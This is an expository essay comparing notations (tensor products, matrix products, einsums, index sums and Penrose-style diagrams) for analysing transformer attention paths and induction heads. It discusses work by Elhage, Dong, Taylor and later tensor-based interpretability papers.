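This is the virtual attention head. Deriving it requires only associativity and the rule for transposing a product. The mixed-product rule expresses the same fact in ⊗ notation. A diagram shows the two heads in a row, with their attention patterns joined along the position line and their weights joined along the other.

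The ⊗ notation does add a way to write a layer without its input. The expression A x Wᵀ has the input x in the middle, so composing two layers means substituting the first layer's output into the formula for the second. With ⊗, each layer is a separate factor, Id ⊗ Id + Σ A^h ⊗ W_h, and the product of two layers expands like (1 + a)(1 + b). The result is the same, but the product form makes the expansion more obvious, which is probably the best argument for the symbol.

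The form also makes it easy to compare attention with convolution, the basic operation of many vision networks. For text, a convolution might add up three terms:

y_i = W_0 x_i + W_1 x_{i−1} + W_2 x_{i−2}

If A^v is the attention pattern in which each token attends to the token v positions back, a convolution is the sum of the terms A^v ⊗ W_v, which is what a set of purely positional attention heads would produce. Elhage and colleagues conclude that attention generalizes convolution. They credit Cordonnier and colleagues with exploring the equivalence in depth, so here too the symbol expresses a result that others had already reached.

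Einsums are better for code and worse for finding paths. One line covers all 144 virtual heads of a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer:

`einsum('gik,gab,hkj,hbc,jc->ia', A2, W2, A1, W1, x)`

The letters g and h index the heads in the second and first layers, respectively. Because neither appears in the output, the program sums over every pair. The code is compact, but nothing in it would prompt a reader to look at the 144 terms one by one.

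*Talking-Heads Attention* (2020) treats heads as one more labelled dimension. It writes attention out step by step, with the number of multiplications in each einsum, then gives a shorter version with "multi-way einsums". Computing the attention scores takes h·n·m·d_k multiplications, or about 3.2 billion for 12 heads of 64 dimensions each and 2,048 positions. The labels make this number easy to calculate, and someone building a fast model needs it more than a list of paths.

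| Notation | Position and content | Multiplying out two layers | Finding single paths | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ⊗ W | Left and right slots | Multiply two factors | One term each | Needs translating |
| A x Wᵀ | Left and right sides | Substitute one layer into the next | One term each | Almost direct |
| Index sum | Different letters | Substitute, with new letters | One term each, but long | Direct |
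| Einsum | Different letters | Add arrays and letters | Hidden in the sum over heads | Already code |
| Diagram | Different lines | Join the lines | One picture each | Copy the labels |

### The induction term

The symbol is least convenient in the attention scores, where the induction mechanism appears. In index notation, the induction term is

score_ij = Σ_k A^prev_jk · t_iᵀ M t_k

with M = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E. As a matrix product, the whole table of scores is

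S = t M tᵀ (A^prev)ᵀ

The first three factors compare every token with every other token. The last factor moves each result one column to the right, so the order of the factors follows the steps of the worked example with A B C A. The einsum is just as short:

`einsum('ia,ab,kb,jk->ij', t, M, t, A_prev)`

With ⊗, the term becomes Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ M. Elhage and colleagues call the need for a third slot a "complicating factor". An ordinary head takes one table and produces another, so A ⊗ W has four indices. An attention score takes two tables, one for queries and one for keys, and produces a table of position pairs, so its tensor has six. For the residual stream of a small model, the full tensor would have about 10 quintillion entries.

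The slots also change meaning. In A ⊗ W, the left slot acts on positions and the right slot on content. In the three-slot version, the first two act on positions, while the third compares two pieces of content. To explain what such a term does, Elhage and colleagues use an ordinary matrix product instead.

That product is enough to derive all 169 terms. Write the residual stream after the first layer as x = Σ_a A^a t W_aᵀ, where a runs over the token's own embedding and the 12 heads. For the embedding, A^a is Id and W_a is W_E. For a head, W_a is W_OV W_E. The scores of a second-layer head are then

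x W_QK xᵀ = Σ_a Σ_b A^a t (W_aᵀ W_QK W_b) tᵀ (A^b)ᵀ

Each term is labeled by the head on the query side and the head on the key side, so a reader who takes Nanda's advice to skip the tensor products can still follow the expansion that contains induction heads.

Once a reader has learned the convention, the three-slot shorthand Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ M is quicker to take in than an index sum, because it puts the two movements of information next to each other. But ⊗ simplifies the algebra less here than anywhere else in the framework. If the symbol helped anyone find induction heads, it more likely did so by giving them the idea that layers can be multiplied out at all.

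### The same path sum without the symbol

Dong and colleagues published their path decomposition in March 2021, nine months before Anthropic's paper, and did not use ⊗. Leaving out a constant from the biases, they write the output as

Σ P_path X W_path

where P_path is the product of the attention patterns along a path and W_path is the product of the weights. They explain that multiplying from the left acts across tokens and multiplying from the right acts on each token separately, which is the distinction that the two slots of ⊗ express. To include skip connections, they add a head 0 whose two matrices are both the identity. This is the "identity head" that Elhage and colleagues considered and decided against.

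Elhage and colleagues claim little novelty for their mathematics, and they call this paper the most striking example of earlier work with the same structure. They also cite the "multi-way einsums" of Shazeer and colleagues. Even where they knew of no earlier paper, they assumed that some researchers already knew the mathematics.

The credit to Dong and colleagues covers the expansion of the logits but not the expansion of the attention scores, which distinguishes induction heads from other heads that copy.

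Dong and colleagues did multiply out attention scores, but they split the vectors differently, writing each token's vector as a part shared by all tokens plus a remainder. The remainders form a matrix R. Of the four terms in the resulting scores, two add the same amount to every score in a row, so they don't change the softmax output. A third depends only on the attended token, so it is the same in every row, which leaves R W_QK Rᵀ as the only term that can make one token attend differently from another.

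This explains why, as they found, attention without skip connections or MLPs makes tokens alike so quickly. As the remainders shrink, R W_QK Rᵀ shrinks with their square, and the rows of the attention pattern become nearly identical. Averaging the remainders with these rows leaves new remainders proportional to the cube of the old ones. Ignoring constants, a remainder of 0.1 falls to 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two.

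The division suited their question, but it could not have produced a term for a previous-token head, because it does not record what each earlier head contributed. They used the same kind of algebra as the 2021 framework but chose different things to add up.

Their experiments were also unlikely to reveal induction heads. They trained six-layer networks to memorize random labels for 500 sentences, to sort eight letters, and to find which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. They then tested paths of different lengths separately. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. This resembles the later finding that virtual heads contribute little to a small language model. But continuing a repeated sequence doesn't help with any of these tasks, and the main text describes nothing like an induction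 head.

The comparison therefore shows that one can derive the path sum for the logits without ⊗. It doesn't show whether ⊗ would have helped Dong and colleagues discover induction heads, because their aim, tasks and way of dividing the scores also differed. A fair test would need two groups using different notations to look for mechanisms in the same language models.

### Taylor's diagrams

Taylor redraws the 2021 framework in diagrams, in a paper also posted on LessWrong as *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability*. The diagrams are most useful when there are many arrays. One of Taylor's examples joins ten tensors by 13 shared indices. With index letters, a reader has to match all the letters to find out what kind of object the result is. In the diagram, the reader can see that no leg is left free, so the result is a single number.

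Taylor's diagram of GPT-2 makes it especially clear that when the attention patterns are frozen, they are the only tensors on the position line, so nothing else can move information between tokens. Diagrams also make it easy to see that inserting a matrix and its inverse on any connecting line doesn't change the result, which is why Nanda advises multiplying matrices together before interpreting them.

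For a two-layer model, Taylor lists all three kinds of composition together. The list has ten terms if each layer is treated as a unit. Two don't involve the second layer. The other eight arise because the second layer's queries, keys and values can each come from the original embeddings or from the first layer. Three of the ten terms contain no composition, three contain one kind, and four combine several. With 12 separate heads in each layer, the list would have 1 + 12 + 12 × 13³ = 26,377 terms.

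Elhage and colleagues need two expansions to cover what Taylor combines in one list, but theirs are exact (layer normalisation aside). Taylor admits that the combined list is not strictly true, because softmax doesn't act on each term separately, but calls the nonlinearities "pretty linear". This is optimistic for a head that puts most of its attention on one position. If four positions have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.25. A term that adds 3 to one score raises that position's weight to 0.87. Two such terms together raise it only to 0.99, so their effects aren't additive.

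Taylor also builds an induction head by hand, using an identity matrix for the matching and a pattern with 1s just below the diagonal as the previous-token head. Given six random vectors repeated three times, the circuit produces the familiar stripe. This explains a known mechanism more clearly, at least for readers who like pictures, but it is not a new finding about trained models. Taylor suggests that the preference for diagrams may be personal.

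The published code for this toy head also shows how easy it is to get labels wrong. It should match tokens by computing x_i · x_{j−1}, but the printed einsum reverses two pairs of labels and computes x_{i+1} · x_j. It therefore compares the attended token with the token after the current one, which a language model has no access to.

On text that repeats every six tokens, both versions attend to almost the same places, so the plot looks right. They differ on a sequence such as A B C A D. At the second A, the intended head attends to B because B follows the first A. The printed version requires an earlier D, and there is none.

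This kind of mistake is still possible with diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong post was unsure whether one of its vectors should point left or right, and remarked that turning the page upside down would swap the two. The swap makes no difference to a dot product, but reversing the two legs of a previous-token head's attention pattern makes the head attend to the next token instead.

### Tensors and diagrams in later work

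More recent work with these notations has mostly had other goals. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) uses Penrose diagrams to design models that are interpretable by construction. Barbiero finds PyTorch's einsum hard to read at a glance, but each of his diagrams translates directly into einsum code.

Taylor's main case is Steerling-8B, an interpretable language model. His diagram shows a residual model and translates into 33 lines of PyTorch. Both the diagram and the code describe the architecture its developers built. An induction head forms during training, so even a perfect diagram of an architecture would not contain one. Taylor could draw the induction circuit only because others had already worked out which weights and attention patterns to put in it.

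*TensorLens* does the opposite of path expansion. It combines the attention, feed-forward layers, normalisation and residual connections of a whole transformer, including the parts that Elhage and colleagues left out, into one high-order tensor that acts as a linear operator for a given input. The paper reports richer representations than earlier methods for combining attention matrices across heads and layers, and proposes the tensor as a basis for interpretability tools. But a single operator for the whole model does not by itself show which head supplied an induction head's keys, and finding that out would require decomposing the operator again.

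*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* changes the model to fit the algebra. A tensor network allows only polynomial nonlinearities, so the paper replaces softmax with a polynomial, in the simplest case by squaring each attention score. The author guesses that performance ends up between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better.

With such a model, one could continue the path expansion through the attention pattern, because the square of a sum multiplies out into separate terms. The induction term would then appear in the logits, and one would not have to freeze the attention patterns first. The expansion would have far more terms, since squaring a score with 169 terms gives 28,561 products for each second-layer head, before including its values. No choice of symbol makes this expansion possible for an ordinary transformer, because softmax prevents it.
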